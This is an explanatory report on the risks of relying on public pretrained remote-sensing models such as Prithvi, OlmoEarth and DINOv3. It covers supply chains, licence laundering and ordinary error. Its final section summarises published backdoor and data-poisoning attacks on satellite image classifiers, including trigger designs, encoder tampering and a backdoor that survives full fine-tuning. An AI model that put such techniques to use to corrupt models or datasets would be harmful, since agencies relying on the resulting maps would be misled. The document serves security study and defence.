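# Risks of relying on public pretrained models in remote sensing

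## How remote sensing reuses public models and datasets

Remote sensing is the measurement of the Earth's surface from satellites or aircraft, mostly with images. Governments, companies and charities use it to map floods, crops, forests and buildings, and they now make many of these maps with machine-learning models. Most of them download a pretrained model, which somebody else has trained on a large dataset and released for others to adapt, and train it a little further on a small set of labelled images. This saves a great deal of labour and computing, but a fault in the downloaded model, whether accidental or planted by an attacker, can pass into every map made with it.

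### Images, bands and labels

An ordinary photograph records three bands of visible light, which are red, green and blue. Multispectral optical sensors on satellites also measure reflected sunlight, but they split it into more bands, some of them infrared. Water reflects very little shortwave infrared, so a flooded field that looks brown in a photograph is dark in that band. Radar sensors send out microwaves and measure what comes back, so they work at night and through cloud. Much of the free imagery comes from two European missions. Sentinel-2 records 13 optical bands and Sentinel-1 supplies two radar channels, as Blumenstiel, Fraccaro and colleagues (2025) describe in *TerraMesh*, their paper on a large training dataset.

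Spatial resolution is the area of ground that one pixel represents. Landsat pixels are 30 metres wide in the relevant bands, Sentinel-2 pixels are 10, 20 or 60 metres wide depending on the band, and the commercial supplier Maxar sells images with pixels about 0.6 metres wide. One 30-metre Landsat pixel covers the same area as about 2,500 Maxar pixels. Landsat images therefore contain almost none of the detail that a model trained to find roofs in Maxar images needs.

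Remote sensing has plenty of images but few labels. Labelling a flood image means marking each pixel as water or land, which *Foundation Models in Remote Sensing* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as slow and costly over large areas. Ground measurements are even harder to get. *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (Imtiaz, Azadani and Alamdari, 2026) calls them expensive, delayed, unevenly spread and often tied to one field campaign. Many labelled datasets are therefore small. UC Merced, a collection of aerial scenes from 2010, holds 2,100 images, according to *EarthNets* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 500 datasets.

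### Pretraining and three ways to reuse a model

Pretraining reduces the need for scarce labels by starting with unlabelled images. IBM, NASA and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany worked with several universities to build Prithvi-EO-2.0, which was trained as a masked autoencoder (Szwarcman, Roy et al., 2024). The training software cuts each image into square patches and hides a random subset. The model's encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers called features, and a decoder predicts the hidden patches from those features. The software then adjusts the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it computes) to reduce the mean squared error between the predicted and real pixels. After 400 passes through the training images, the features contain a good deal of information about how land, water and vegetation are arranged. Users generally keep the encoder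 and attach their own decoder.

Other developers use contrastive learning. They train the encoder to give similar features to two views of the same place, such as one from spring and one from autumn, and different features to different places. Imtiaz and colleagues point out that if the pairing trains the encoder to ignore a flood or an algal bloom, the features may lose the signal needed by a later user, who had no say in how the views were paired.

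The user's own model, called the downstream model, consists of the public encoder *f* and the final layers *g* that the user adds. Its prediction for an image *x* is *g*(*f*(*x*)). Users differ in how much of the model they train.

**Frozen encoder.** The user trains *g* and leaves *f* as published. One model on the hosting site Hugging Face, *betaearth-dinov3-vitl16*, adds 2.1 million trained parameters to a 304-million-parameter encoder from Meta, so more than 99% of the finished model comes from Meta. The uploader stores only the parameters they trained, and the software fetches the encoder when it runs.

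In **full fine-tuning**, the user trains *f* and *g* together, starting from the published weights. This takes more computing, though far less than pretraining. Szwarcman and colleagues ran each of their fine-tuning experiments on a single graphics processor, while pretraining the 300-million-parameter Prithvi took 80 processors and about 21,000 processor-hours. Low-rank adaptation, a variant that needs less computing, keeps the published weights fixed and trains small extra matrices alongside them.

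**Precomputed embeddings.** The publisher runs *f* over the images and releases the resulting features, called embeddings. The user trains *g* on them and may never see *f*. The Allen Institute for AI's *OlmoEarth* (2025) notes that Google distributes AlphaEarth Foundations this way, releasing annual embeddings but not the model. Embeddings are convenient, but mistakes in them are hard to notice. Clay, an open-source project, published embeddings of American aerial photographs and later found that its software had failed, without raising an error, to rescale the pixel values before they entered the encoder. Clay posted a notice and a corrected set. Anyone already using the first set would have seen nothing wrong in its lists of 1,024 numbers. They could at least rerun Clay's public model on the images, which AlphaEarth's users cannot do.

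### One flood map, from satellite to screen

Prithvi's flood model is a convenient example because its makers documented most of the steps. The images come from Landsat 8 and 9, which NASA and the US Geological Survey run, and from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites. NASA harmonises the two sets of images into a single archive at 30-metre resolution, with a new image of most places every two or three days.

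The Prithvi team built a pretraining dataset from that archive. They used two existing maps, one of land cover and one of ecological regions, to choose a varied set of tiles. They cut these into patches of 256 by 256 pixels, each with images from four dates between one and six months apart, and kept the six bands that both satellite families record. They threw out samples with more than 20% cloud, removed faulty tiles from central Greenland and kept fewer samples of open sea and desert. This left 4.2 million training samples. They pretrained the model on Jülich's JUWELS supercomputer and uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, a company that runs the main model hub, a site where people publish models and datasets for download.

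Users can adapt those weights with TerraTorch, an IBM library that lets them choose an encoder, a decoder and a dataset by editing a configuration file. In *TerraTorch* (2025), Gomes, Blumenstiel and colleagues describe building the library on four other open-source packages (PyTorch Lightning, TorchGeo, timm and Segmentation Models PyTorch). Each package has its own maintainers, so IBM controls TerraTorch itself but not everything a user installs with it.

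The Prithvi team trained its model to sort pixels into water and land using labels from Sen1Floods11, a public dataset from the flood-mapping company Cloud to Street. The version they used has 446 labelled images from 11 floods, about one for every 9,400 pretraining samples. The resulting model is on Hugging Face as IBM-NASA's *Prithvi-EO-2.0-300M-TL-Sen1Floods11*.

Third parties redistribute the flood models. The mapping company Esri offers an earlier one to users of its ArcGIS software, according to ArcGIS's *Introduction to the model*. An unrelated Hugging Face account has a page called *PrithviFlood* that repeats much of the official description. Another upload, *prithvi-sen1floods11*, is a personal fine-tune. Its owner labels it unofficial and tells users to verify the licence, but one line names both Prithvi version 1 and version 2 as the starting model. These are different models,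 and version 1 was trained only on images of the United States.

The final product of the chain is a map, such as the one NASA published of flooding near Charlotte, North Carolina, on 7 October 2024, after Hurricane Helene. NASA credited the map to "Prithvi-EO" without a version number, so readers could not tell from the caption which weights file produced it.

Ai2's *The OlmoEarth Platform* (2026) describes a wildfire-risk map of all of North America that took about 30.5 hours to compute. To make maps on this scale, the platform keeps its own index of where images are stored, chooses a source for each area, and switches to another provider when one fails. A downstream model therefore continues to depend on outside image suppliers after its training has finished.

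### From everyday photographs to geospatial foundation models

Remote sensing teams first borrowed encoders from computer vision, typically ones trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. What these encoders learn about edges and textures transfers reasonably well to aerial scenes, but they learn nothing about infrared bands or radar, which the photographs don't contain. Imtiaz and colleagues add that an encoder trained on web images also learns nothing about such things as the light leaving a water surface or the shadows of terrain.

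A geospatial foundation model is a large encoder pretrained on Earth observation data and meant for many tasks. It removes part of the mismatch between photographs and satellite images, but remote sensing still borrows from models and methods developed for photographs. TerraTorch still offers the encoders in timm, a general vision library. The satellite version of Meta's DINOv3 uses nearly the same training recipe as the version for web images, and takes only red, green and blue bands. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that, for a French forest dataset with a fourth, infrared band, Meta's researchers averaged the encoder's weights for the three colours and used the average for infrared. When a dataset's bands differ from those Prithvi was pretrained on, TerraTorch copies the weights for the bands that match and sets the rest to random numbers, so the model has to learn the new bands during fine-tuning.

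The five families below were all available in 2026. Their training data overlap more than the list of publishers would suggest.

| Model | Publisher | Training data | Host | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlmoEarth | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | Sentinel-1, Sentinel-2, Landsat 8 and six map layers, at 285,288 locations | Hugging Face | Ai2 |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0 | IBM, NASA, Jülich | 4.2 million samples from Landsat and Sentinel-2 | Hugging Face | Szwarcman and colleagues |
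| TerraMind | IBM, European Space Agency, Jülich | TerraMesh: 9 million samples from Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2, with elevation, land cover and captions | Hugging Face | Blumenstiel and colleagues |
| Clay v1 | Clay | Landsat, Sentinel-1, Sentinel-2, MODIS, and aerial images of the US and New Zealand | Hugging Face | Clay |
| DINOv3, satellite version | Meta | 493 million Maxar colour images at 0.6 metres | Hugging Face | *DINOv3* |

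One company hosts all five models, and four of them were trained on Sentinel-2 images. A change in how the space agency processes those images could therefore affect most of the field at once, and something like this may already have happened. Blumenstiel and colleagues tried to add land cover and tree height layers to TerraMesh by running an existing public model for each on newer images. The models predicted ice in deserts and negative tree heights, and the researchers left both layers out. They suspect the errors arose because both models were trained on images from 2019 or 2020, before the processing changed in 2021.

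TerraMesh merges two earlier datasets, whose images came from three different hosting platforms, and adds a land-cover map from Esri and cloud masks from another team's model. *TerraMind* (Jakubik, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added captions written by a general image-and-language model. A user who fine-tunes TerraMind inherits some errors from each of these sources, usually without knowing that TerraMind depends on them.

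Ai2 trained OlmoEarth v1.1 on the same data as the first version and cut computing costs by up to two thirds, but Tseng (2026) reports in *OlmoEarth v1.1* that performance fell on some tasks. A team that tested the first version therefore has to test the new one too.

### What can go wrong, and when dependence is excessive

The supply chain of a deployed model is everything that went into it (images, labels, weights and code) and the people and hosts that handled them. Provenance is the record of that chain, showing where a model or dataset came from and who changed it. A full record for the Charlotte map would run from the satellites to the exact weights file.

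Attackers can attack a model at several points. Poisoning means altering training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves, for example by relabelling flooded pixels as land. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. A flood model with a backdoor could map water correctly in every image without the trigger, so it would do well in ordinary tests. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by altering the model's weights directly. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make the model err. It requires no tampering with the model, and it is easier to compute if the attacker can download the encoder.

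Dependence on a public model becomes excessive when the user has not checked the model, the user cannot replace it in reasonable time, or the systems meant to cross-check it also use it. Reusing a public model, even often, is not a mistake in itself.

Checking means testing the exact file in use, on data from the user's own region and sensor and for the user's own task. Neither the publisher's results nor a test of an earlier version counts as checking.

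A team that maps land cover once a year can spend a month replacing a model, but that is too long for a flood-response team. Few users could repeat Prithvi's pretraining, but they seldom need to, because they can switch to another public encoder if they have kept their labels and a test set. Gomes and colleagues tuned four encoders on Sen1Floods11 and on a set of burn scars, which took between 4 and 46 hours on one processor. The overlap between predicted and true areas differed between the best and worst encoders by little more than two percentage points for water and by seven for burned land. Replacing the encoder in a flood model thus looks fairly easy, at least on that test. Users of embeddings are worse off if the publisher withdraws them, because they have to retrain every model that used them on different embeddings.

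Sharing is the easiest of the three to overlook. Suppose two agencies each run a flood model that misses 10% of flooded pixels, and each uses the other's map as a check. If the misses are independent, both maps will miss the same 1% of flooded pixels. If both models use the same encoder and it causes the misses, both maps could miss the same pixels up to 10% of the time, and the agencies would take the agreement between their maps as confirmation.

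## Four views of the risk

Any team that downloads an encoder has to decide how much to check before relying on it. Organisations that publish models mostly think reuse is the sensible default. Security researchers don't trust a downloaded model until somebody has tested it. Others think the worry about attackers is misplaced. Some of them expect users to have licensing problems, while others expect users to publish wrong maps because the model never worked well in their region.

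### Reuse is the sound default

The first argument for reuse is the amount of computing that pretraining requires. Pretraining the larger version of Prithvi-EO-2.0 took 240 graphics processors and roughly 58,000 processor-hours, according to *Towards Scalable and Generalizable Earth Observation Data Mining via Foundation Model Composition* (2025). A county agriculture office does not have the resources for that. In November 2026 Ai2 announced a partnership with Taylor Geospatial, which produces open mapping data, and argued that few teams have the resources to pretrain, evaluate and maintain an open model.

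Reuse also reduces the need for labelled data. Global Mangrove Watch, which maps the world's mangroves, had about 5.8 million labelled samples. Ai2 fine-tuned OlmoEarth on 10,000 of them and beat the project's existing results, according to Ai2's account in Geo Week News' *Ai2's OlmoEarth Platform Aims to Improve Environmental Monitoring*. Ai2 is describing its own model, but the saving is large enough to matter even if the account is much too optimistic. Ai2's *Introducing OlmoEarth Platform* (2025) gives a more local example. In Nandi County, Kenya, the International Food Policy Research Institute adapted a crop-mapping model with local field data and can now update the county's maps far more often than the previous norm of every five years.

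The European Space Agency (ESA) makes much the same argument about hardware. ESA Φ-lab's *Less is more* (2025) describes two small versions of TerraMind that users can fine-tune on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. Nicolas Longépé, a data scientist at the lab, said these versions move AI from research centres and companies "to the hands of the many who need it most". The University of Cambridge team behind another model, Tessera, gives away yearly embeddings for 2017 to 2025 without requiring registration. In ESA's *Tessera AI model offers accessible way to view Earth* (2026), one of the project's leaders says ecologists, conservationists, plant scientists and zoologists gain most.

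Publishing the weights also lets people find uses that the developers did not think of. NASA's *Planet in a Program* (2026) describes one group that wrote to the agency unprompted about using Prithvi to predict where locusts would breed in Africa.

Holders of this view also answer worries about safety by arguing that outsiders can inspect an open model. Ai2 offers OlmoEarth's weights, pretraining data and code for download, and users can run the models offline, so they can keep using them if Ai2 withdraws them. IBM Research's *Leading the way in open Earth observation AI* contrasts IBM's models with AlphaEarth, which outsiders cannot test in depth on public benchmarks because Google keeps it closed.

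That seems right as a comparison between open and closed models, but we learn less from it about how safe an open model is. Nobody can read 600 million weights and see what they do. A user can check published training data for bad images or labels, but the data do not prove that the publisher used them to train the released weights. Proving that would require repeating the pretraining, the expense the user wanted to avoid.

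### A downloaded model is untrusted until tested

Security researchers conclude instead that the same shortage of labels makes attacks more likely. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022) observe in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* that the shortage leads researchers to use other people's datasets or trained models. They write that attackers can exploit any step from data collection to deployment, and that the probability of an attack during training is "greatly increased" when outsiders have handled the early steps.

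Xu and colleagues write the aim of a backdoor attack as a sum that the attacker tries to make as small as possible:

errors on clean images + *a* × (triggers that fail) + *b* × (triggers that a detector notices)

The attacker chooses *a* and *b* according to how much reliability and stealth matter. Like an honest developer, the attacker wants to avoid errors on clean images, so good test results do not rule out an attack.

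Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, extend the concern to models that nobody has tampered with. They accept that reuse cuts costs and improves performance, but warn that an attacker can download the same encoder, compute a perturbation on it, and use that perturbation against downstream models without knowing what those models are for. They think the field has "largely overlooked" this. If they are right, getting a genuine file from a trustworthy publisher is not enough to prevent such an attack.

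How much this risk matters depends on who would gain from a wrong answer. In arms control, a state may have a strong reason to hide a site from satellite analysts, but it is harder to think of anyone with a similar motive to falsify a map of hedgerows. Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences writes about the arms control case. Her *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025) considers four threats: poisoned data, inputs altered to evade a model, attempts to infer the training data, and attempts to copy the model. She proposes a six-part defence that starts with controlling the quality of data and models and access to them, and ends with contingency planning. She returned to the subject in *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

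Fairly few people hold this view for remote sensing. Bai and Xu worked on both the 2022 review and the 2025 attack, so the two papers are not independent sources. Xu and colleagues also do not quantify "greatly increased". They describe research on backdoors in the field as still in its infancy, and William & Mary geoLab's *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)* likewise starts from the premise that little is known about how vulnerable these models are or how well anyone can defend them. This lack of knowledge is a reason to test a model, but it leaves open how likely the test is to find anything.

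### Legal trouble is likelier than an attack

Jewitt and colleagues, who study the licensing of public models and datasets, argue that a model's licence label does not show what rights apply to the material used to build it. The uploader chooses the label, but the images, annotations and earlier weights that went into the model may each have their own terms, and the uploader cannot grant permissions they never had. Licence laundering occurs when these terms disappear or change as people pass data and models along. It can happen through carelessness alone, without an attacker.

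This can easily happen in remote sensing because so much imagery is commercial. *Responsible AI for Earth Observation* (Ghamisi, Yu et al., 2024) cites a Norwegian programme that supplies commercial satellite images of the tropics for non-commercial work on sustainability. Suppose that a student pretrains an encoder on such images and uploads it under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use. An insurance company that fine-tunes the encoder would see only the Apache licence and would not learn that the images were supplied for non-commercial use.

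The best argument for worrying about missing permissions first is that the problem can arise with any download, whereas a backdoor requires somebody with the skill and a reason to plant one. Accuracy tests cannot reveal that a permission is missing, and fine-tuning cannot supply it, though fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor.

Publishers can reply that openness helps here too. IBM trains its Earth observation models on open-access images and releases them under permissive licences. In VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning*, Noah Smith of Ai2 makes the general argument about a language model, Olmo 3, reasoning that companies can see the training data and so can trust that it included nothing it shouldn't have. This reply is fair for a model that comes straight from a publisher who discloses everything. It is weaker for the satellite version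 of DINOv3, which Meta trained on Maxar's proprietary images, and for the many re-uploads whose owners say little about what they changed.

### Ordinary error is likelier than either

Most wrong maps probably have ordinary causes. The rescaling failure in Clay's embeddings and the predictions of ice in deserts occurred without an attack or a legal problem. The people who emphasise this kind of failure are mostly researchers who compare models. In *Geospatial Foundation Models to Enable Progress on Sustainable Development Goals*, Ghamisi, Yu and colleagues (2025) found across 16 tasks that pretrained models often, but not always, beat models trained from scratch. They concluded that no general claim of superiority holds.

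Publishers' announcements give users little help in choosing a model. They don't show, for example, which encoder will find water under the trees in a flood agency's own delta. IBM reports that TerraMind leads two public benchmarks, PANGAEA and GEO-Bench-2. According to GeekWire, Ai2 reports that OlmoEarth did well against models from IBM, NASA and Meta. Both can be true, since the tests differ. IBM also says that DINOv3 is strong on high-resolution colour images, while Prithvi and TerraMind are ahead on tasks that need more bands or images from several dates.

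Good scores can also mislead for reasons particular to maps. Places near each other look alike, so a model tested close to its training sites will appear more accurate than it is further away. Ghamisi and colleagues cite work showing this in their 2024 review, and warn that season, weather and the angle of the sun can make new images unlike the training images. They add that overall accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare. For example, if water covers 2% of a district, a model that never predicts water can still be 98% accurate.

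This view has the most direct support of the four, because anyone can observe the errors by testing. It could still mislead a team that tests only on ordinary images, since those tests measure ordinary error and give no evidence about triggers or permissions.

### Where the views agree

Several researchers hold more than one of these views. Pedram Ghamisi, a remote sensing researcher, co-wrote the 2022 security review and led the 2025 comparison, which recommends fine-tuning public models because it needs fewer labels and less energy. The 2024 review treats adversarial attacks as a serious hazard and also calls open data and code a core element of reproducible science, partly because they let others check results.

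Publishers have also moved closer to the evaluators' view. Ai2's partnership with Taylor Geospatial includes shared benchmarks for comparing models, and the partners want practitioners to help choose the tasks. This suggests that they don't think existing results are good enough.

Part of the apparent disagreement arises because people use "trust" to mean different things. *Trust in foundation models and GenAI* (McKenzie, Janowicz and Kessler, 2025) separates trust in the training data, in the model's workings and in the people who made it. A user could reasonably trust NASA, doubt that Prithvi works on Arctic rivers, and suspect that a copy of Prithvi on a stranger's account is not the one NASA released.

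A team could broadly accept all four views by downloading a public encoder, confirming where the file came from, reading the terms and testing the finished model on local data. But few teams have time to do all of this well. With a week to spare, a team worried about tampering would look for triggers, a team worried about licences would trace the training data, and a team worried about error would label a local test set. The best use of that week depends on questions that are still disputed.

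### The disputed questions

1. **Does tampering survive fine-tuning?** Altered weights stay in a frozen encoder, although the user's own final layers may not respond to the trigger as the attacker hoped. Full fine-tuning might remove the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, concludes that backdoored encoders can pass their hidden associations to classifiers even after fine-tuning. "Can" leaves a lot open, especially for users who retrain everything on satellite images.

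2. **Do unaltered public weights help an attacker?** Bai and colleagues think so. Their attacker still has to change the image before the model reads it, either by getting into the image supply or by altering something on the ground, and Xu and colleagues list it as an open question whether perturbations would still work under real imaging conditions. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which is about military uses of AI, raises a different doubt. Attackers can extract a model's parameters or training data using only its predictions, so keeping weights secret may protect users less than they expect.

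3. **How common is compromise?** *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023) classes attacks on machine learning in satellite systems as "prospective" threats, inferred from how operators use the technology and from attacks on other systems. A lack of known cases could mean that attacks are rare. It could also mean that hardly anyone looks, since a team that never tests for a backdoor will never report one.

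4. **Which licence terms bind the user?** The crux is whether conditions on training images carry over to the weights, and from there to a downstream model and its maps. If they stop at the images, a user mainly has to worry about the licences on the weights and the code. If they carry over, the user may have obligations to the owner of every dataset in the supply chain, including owners that the model's page does not name.

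5. **Can users trust published results?** Nobody has to suspect dishonesty to answer no. A publisher's results may be accurate for its own test sites and wrong for the user's. Advocates of reuse need the results to be at least good enough for drawing up a shortlist, and the evaluators doubt that even this is always so.

6. **Can users detect tampering?** Several existing methods need the original pretraining data, which users of third-party encoders often cannot get, according to *BackdoorIDS* (2026). Its own method examines images as they reach the model and needs no extra data or training, and it outperformed earlier detectors on a range of encoders. Ai2 and IBM publish pretraining data, so their users could in principle try the older methods too, while users of the satellite DINOv3 could not. If cheap detection works on satellite models, security researchers have much less reason to object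 to reuse. If it doesn't, users have to depend largely on knowing where the file came from.

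## Can a poisoned dataset or encoder corrupt a satellite model?

Researchers have planted working backdoors in models that classify aerial and satellite scenes, some by poisoning the training images and others by altering an encoder's weights. The latest of these backdoors survives full fine-tuning, which weakens or erases most earlier ones. These were all laboratory experiments, mostly with three-colour images and networks built for photographs, so applying the results to a model such as Prithvi takes some judgement.

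### The definition and the two routes

Let *F* be the user's whole downstream model, the public encoder *f* followed by the user's final layers *g*. Let *x* be an ordinary image whose correct label is *y*, and let *T*(*x*) be the same image with the trigger added. The model has a backdoor if

*F*(*x*) = *y* for nearly all ordinary images, and

*F*(*T*(*x*)) = *y*\* for nearly all triggered images,

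where *y*\* is a label that the attacker chose, such as "parking lot". This is a targeted attack. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the label to be wrong, so any answer other than *y* counts as a success. Published success rates for the two kinds of attack are not comparable, because it is easier to make a model wrong than to make it wrong in one particular way.

One way to corrupt a model is to poison its training data, which requires no access to the model itself. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images, changes their labels and publishes the dataset. When a user trains a model on it in the normal way, the model learns the trigger like any other useful cue.

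The attacker can instead tamper with the encoder, by changing the weights of a working one and publishing the result. A classifier built on it can inherit the fault even if the user's own images and labels are perfect. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) explains why. Its tampered encoder gives every triggered image nearly the same features as an ordinary picture *r* from the attacker's target class, so *f*(*T*(*x*)) ≈ *f*(*r*). The user has correctly trained *g* to label pictures like *r* as *y*\*, so *g*(*f*(*T*(*x*))) will usually equal *y*\* too. Because *g* receives only the features, it cannot distinguish a triggered forest from a real parking lot. The tampered encoder leaves the features of ordinary images almost unchanged, so clean accuracy stays high.

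This argument is strongest when the user freezes the encoder. Full fine-tuning also changes *f*, so the features of triggered images may drift away from those of *r*.

### A worked example with 2,100 images

The UC Merced land-use dataset has 21 classes of 100 aerial images each. If a user trains on half of it, or 1,050 images, a 5% poisoning rate affects about 52 of them. If the attacker's target class is "parking lot", the model would train on about 50 real parking lots and about 52 other scenes that carry both the trigger and a false "parking lot" label.

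To measure clean accuracy, the user runs the model on the other 1,050 images without the trigger. If it labels 945 correctly, its clean accuracy is 945 / 1,050, or 90%.

To measure the attack success rate, a tester adds the trigger to the test images and counts how many the model then classifies as parking lots. It makes sense to exclude the 50 or so test images that really show parking lots, because classifying them that way isn't evidence that the attack worked. If the model classifies 850 of the remaining 1,000 as parking lots, the success rate is 85%.

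Many papers leave the real parking lots in, which gives even a harmless model a score of about 50 / 1,050, or 5%. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) therefore also report a stricter flip rate in *Poison-then-Hide*. It excludes images of the target class and counts a success only if the model gave a different label before the trigger was added. One older attack they tried on UC Merced failed, with a flip rate of 0.02%, but still scored 5.33% by the usual measure.

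### Poisoned remote sensing data

Xu and colleagues credit Brewer and co-workers (2022) with the first backdoor experiment on satellite images. Brewer's team put a white square, 25 pixels wide, in the top left corner of some training images and changed those images' labels. The square covers about 1% of a UC Merced image. They trained a standard network, VGG-16, on UC Merced and on a set of images for judging road quality. The models labelled ordinary images normally but gave the attacker's chosen label when the square was present. However, anyone who scrolled through the training images would have had a good chance of noticing the squares.

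In *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) tried to make the trigger harder to see. A wavelet transform splits an image into a coarse, blurry version and several layers of fine detail. The researchers mixed the coarse version of a trigger image into that of each poisoned image and left the fine detail alone, so roofs and roads kept their sharp edges and only the general tint and shading changed. They made one trigger image by blending ten scenes from the dataset and another by stitching slices of ten scenes together.

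They poisoned 30% of the training images (315 for UC Merced) by changing each label to the next class on the list. The attack was untargeted, and they counted any wrong answer as a success. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, a common image network, including a repeat of Brewer's white square.

| Training data | UC Merced: clean accuracy | UC Merced: attack success | AID: clean accuracy | AID: attack success |
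|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 95.7% | – | 94.7% | – |
| White square | 83.7% | 45.1% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| Wavelet, blended trigger | 92.2% | 73.3% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| Wavelet, stitched trigger | 93.8% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 97.6% |

AID is a larger set of 10,000 scenes from Google Earth. The white square worked poorly on UC Merced but very well on AID, although the poisoned share was the same. AID's training half contained 1,500 poisoned images, nearly five times as many as UC Merced's, so the number of poisoned images may matter as well as the share. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the experiment does not establish whether the number of poisoned images caused the difference.

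At a poisoning rate of 30%, a user who checked 20 labels at random would expect to find about six wrong ones. These results are therefore better evidence of what a backdoor can do than of what an attacker could do undetected. Heavy poisoning can also lower accuracy on clean images, which ordinary tests can detect. With a faint trigger on UC Merced, raising the rate from 10% to 40% cut clean accuracy from about 92% to about 63%.

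Most satellite products are maps, in which the model labels every pixel. Dräger and colleagues also tested poisoning on this task, using aerial images of Vaihingen in Germany and satellite images of Zurich. One poisoned model mapped Zurich's water accurately in ordinary images but labelled it as railway when the trigger was present. The blended wavelet trigger made a network called PSPNet mislabel 90% of the pixels in the Zurich images. With the white square, it mislabelled 8.6%, and some of that was probably ordinary error. The difference is probably because the wavelet trigger covers the whole image, while the square is in one corner and has little influence on pixels far away. Someone who wanted to corrupt a flood map would probably need a pattern spread across the scene.

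In 2022 Xu and colleagues listed backdoors in object detection as an open question, which Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have since studied in *OOBA*. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and names the object. Huang and colleagues poisoned the labels in two public collections, NWPU VHR-10 and DIOR, by shifting the boxes or changing the class names. A detector trained on these labels misplaces or misnames objects when the trigger is present. Objects in aerial images are often tiny, which leaves a detector little to associate with the trigger. The researchers argue that shifting a box helps because the box then includes some of the background. They report that their attack outperforms earlier ones on both collections.

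All of these attacks rely on false labels, so a careful check of the labels could expose them. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) show in *CBV* that false labels aren't always necessary. They altered only the images, left every caption correct, and achieved success rates above 80% on four general models that describe images or answer questions about them. They did not test satellite images. If the method also works on those, a user could confirm every label in a dataset and still train a backdoor into a model.

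### Encoders altered before the user downloads them

Jia and colleagues tested their encoder attack on small everyday photographs. In one experiment, they pretrained an encoder on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tampered with it. They froze the encoder and trained a traffic-sign classifier on top. The classifier labeled 98.6% of signs containing the trigger as "priority sign", compared with 2.8% when it used the untampered encoder. Accuracy on signs without the trigger was 82.3% with the tampered encoder and 81.8% with the untampered one. The attack also worked on encoders that Google and OpenAI had released. However, the trigger was large, a white square covering nearly a tenth of each image.

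The attacker in these experiments had no access to the user's data and needed as little as one picture of the target class. With three different pictures of trucks, each used alone, the success rates were 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. The attack works only if the user's finished classifier recognises the attacker's picture as a truck, and the attacker cannot check that in advance. Using all three pictures together gave a success rate of 99.2%.

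Jia and colleagues also tried dropping the part of their method that keeps the features of ordinary images unchanged. Clean accuracy fell from 76% to 50%, and the attack success rate fell to 9%. The weakened classifier no longer recognised the truck, so matching the truck's features achieved nothing. This kind of attack therefore depends on good performance on ordinary images, which also helps disguise it.

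*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied encoder tampering to satellite images. It attacked users who adapt a model by prompt learning. These users freeze the model and train only a pattern of pixels, such as a border, which the software adds to every image to steer the model towards the new classes. The paper tested three networks pretrained on ImageNet. One task was EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 Sentinel-2 images in ten classes of land use and land cover. The trigger was a white square covering 0.2% of the image, and the target class was "annual crop".

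With a ResNet-50 network, the tampered model labelled 96.9% of triggered images as annual crop, compared with 10.7% for an untampered one. It was also more accurate on ordinary images, at 95.5% against 75.7%. Yang and colleagues explain that their tampering included training on correctly labelled EuroSAT images, so the model had already learned the user's task. A team that compared several encoders on its own test set and kept the most accurate would have picked the one with the backdoor. Tampering lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 72.0%, but a remote sensing team has little reason to test a model on everyday photographs.

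This advantage depends on how well the attacker's data match the user's. A backdoor built for CIFAR-10 users from a different collection of similar photographs still succeeded 97.6% of the time, but clean accuracy was no better than with an untampered model. With photographs of faces, the success rate was 79.3% and clean accuracy was 11.5%, which any user would notice.

The backdoor stays dormant until the user has trained a prompt. In a test on a version built for CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the attacker's answer in 0.10% of images before adaptation, the same rate as in an untampered model, so someone who tested only the downloaded file would find nothing. The attack works only if the user chooses prompt learning and follows the provider's scheme for matching old classes to new ones, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*.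 The article adds that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

### Full fine-tuning

Until recently, users who retrained the whole encoder had good reason to think they were fairly safe. Jin and colleagues cite an older backdoor attack, Latent Backdoor, whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tuned every layer. They set out to build a backdoor that would instead become active during full fine-tuning. Their method trains the encoder on the expected task and the backdoor together, using a trigger computed to work on simulated copies of the user's finished model. It then suppresses the encoder's response to the trigger before release.

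The table shows results for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then fully fine-tuned on RESISC, a dataset of remote sensing scenes in 45 classes. The other four attacks are earlier designs for hiding a backdoor in a pretrained model.

| Attack | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning | Clean accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 0.01% | 87.1% | 92.9% |
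| FAB | 97.3% | 22.4% | 93.0% |
| Hibernated | 7.0% | 12.3% | 93.1% |
| NeuBA | 97.8% | 7.5% | 92.6% |
| Latent | 1.3% | 2.3% | 92.5% |

The two lowest figures after fine-tuning show no real effect from the attacks. NeuBA is untargeted, and its 7.5% is about the model's ordinary error rate. Latent's 2.3% is about what chance would give with 45 classes. Fine-tuning therefore remains a fairly good defense against attacks that weren't designed to withstand it, but it did very little against the one that was.

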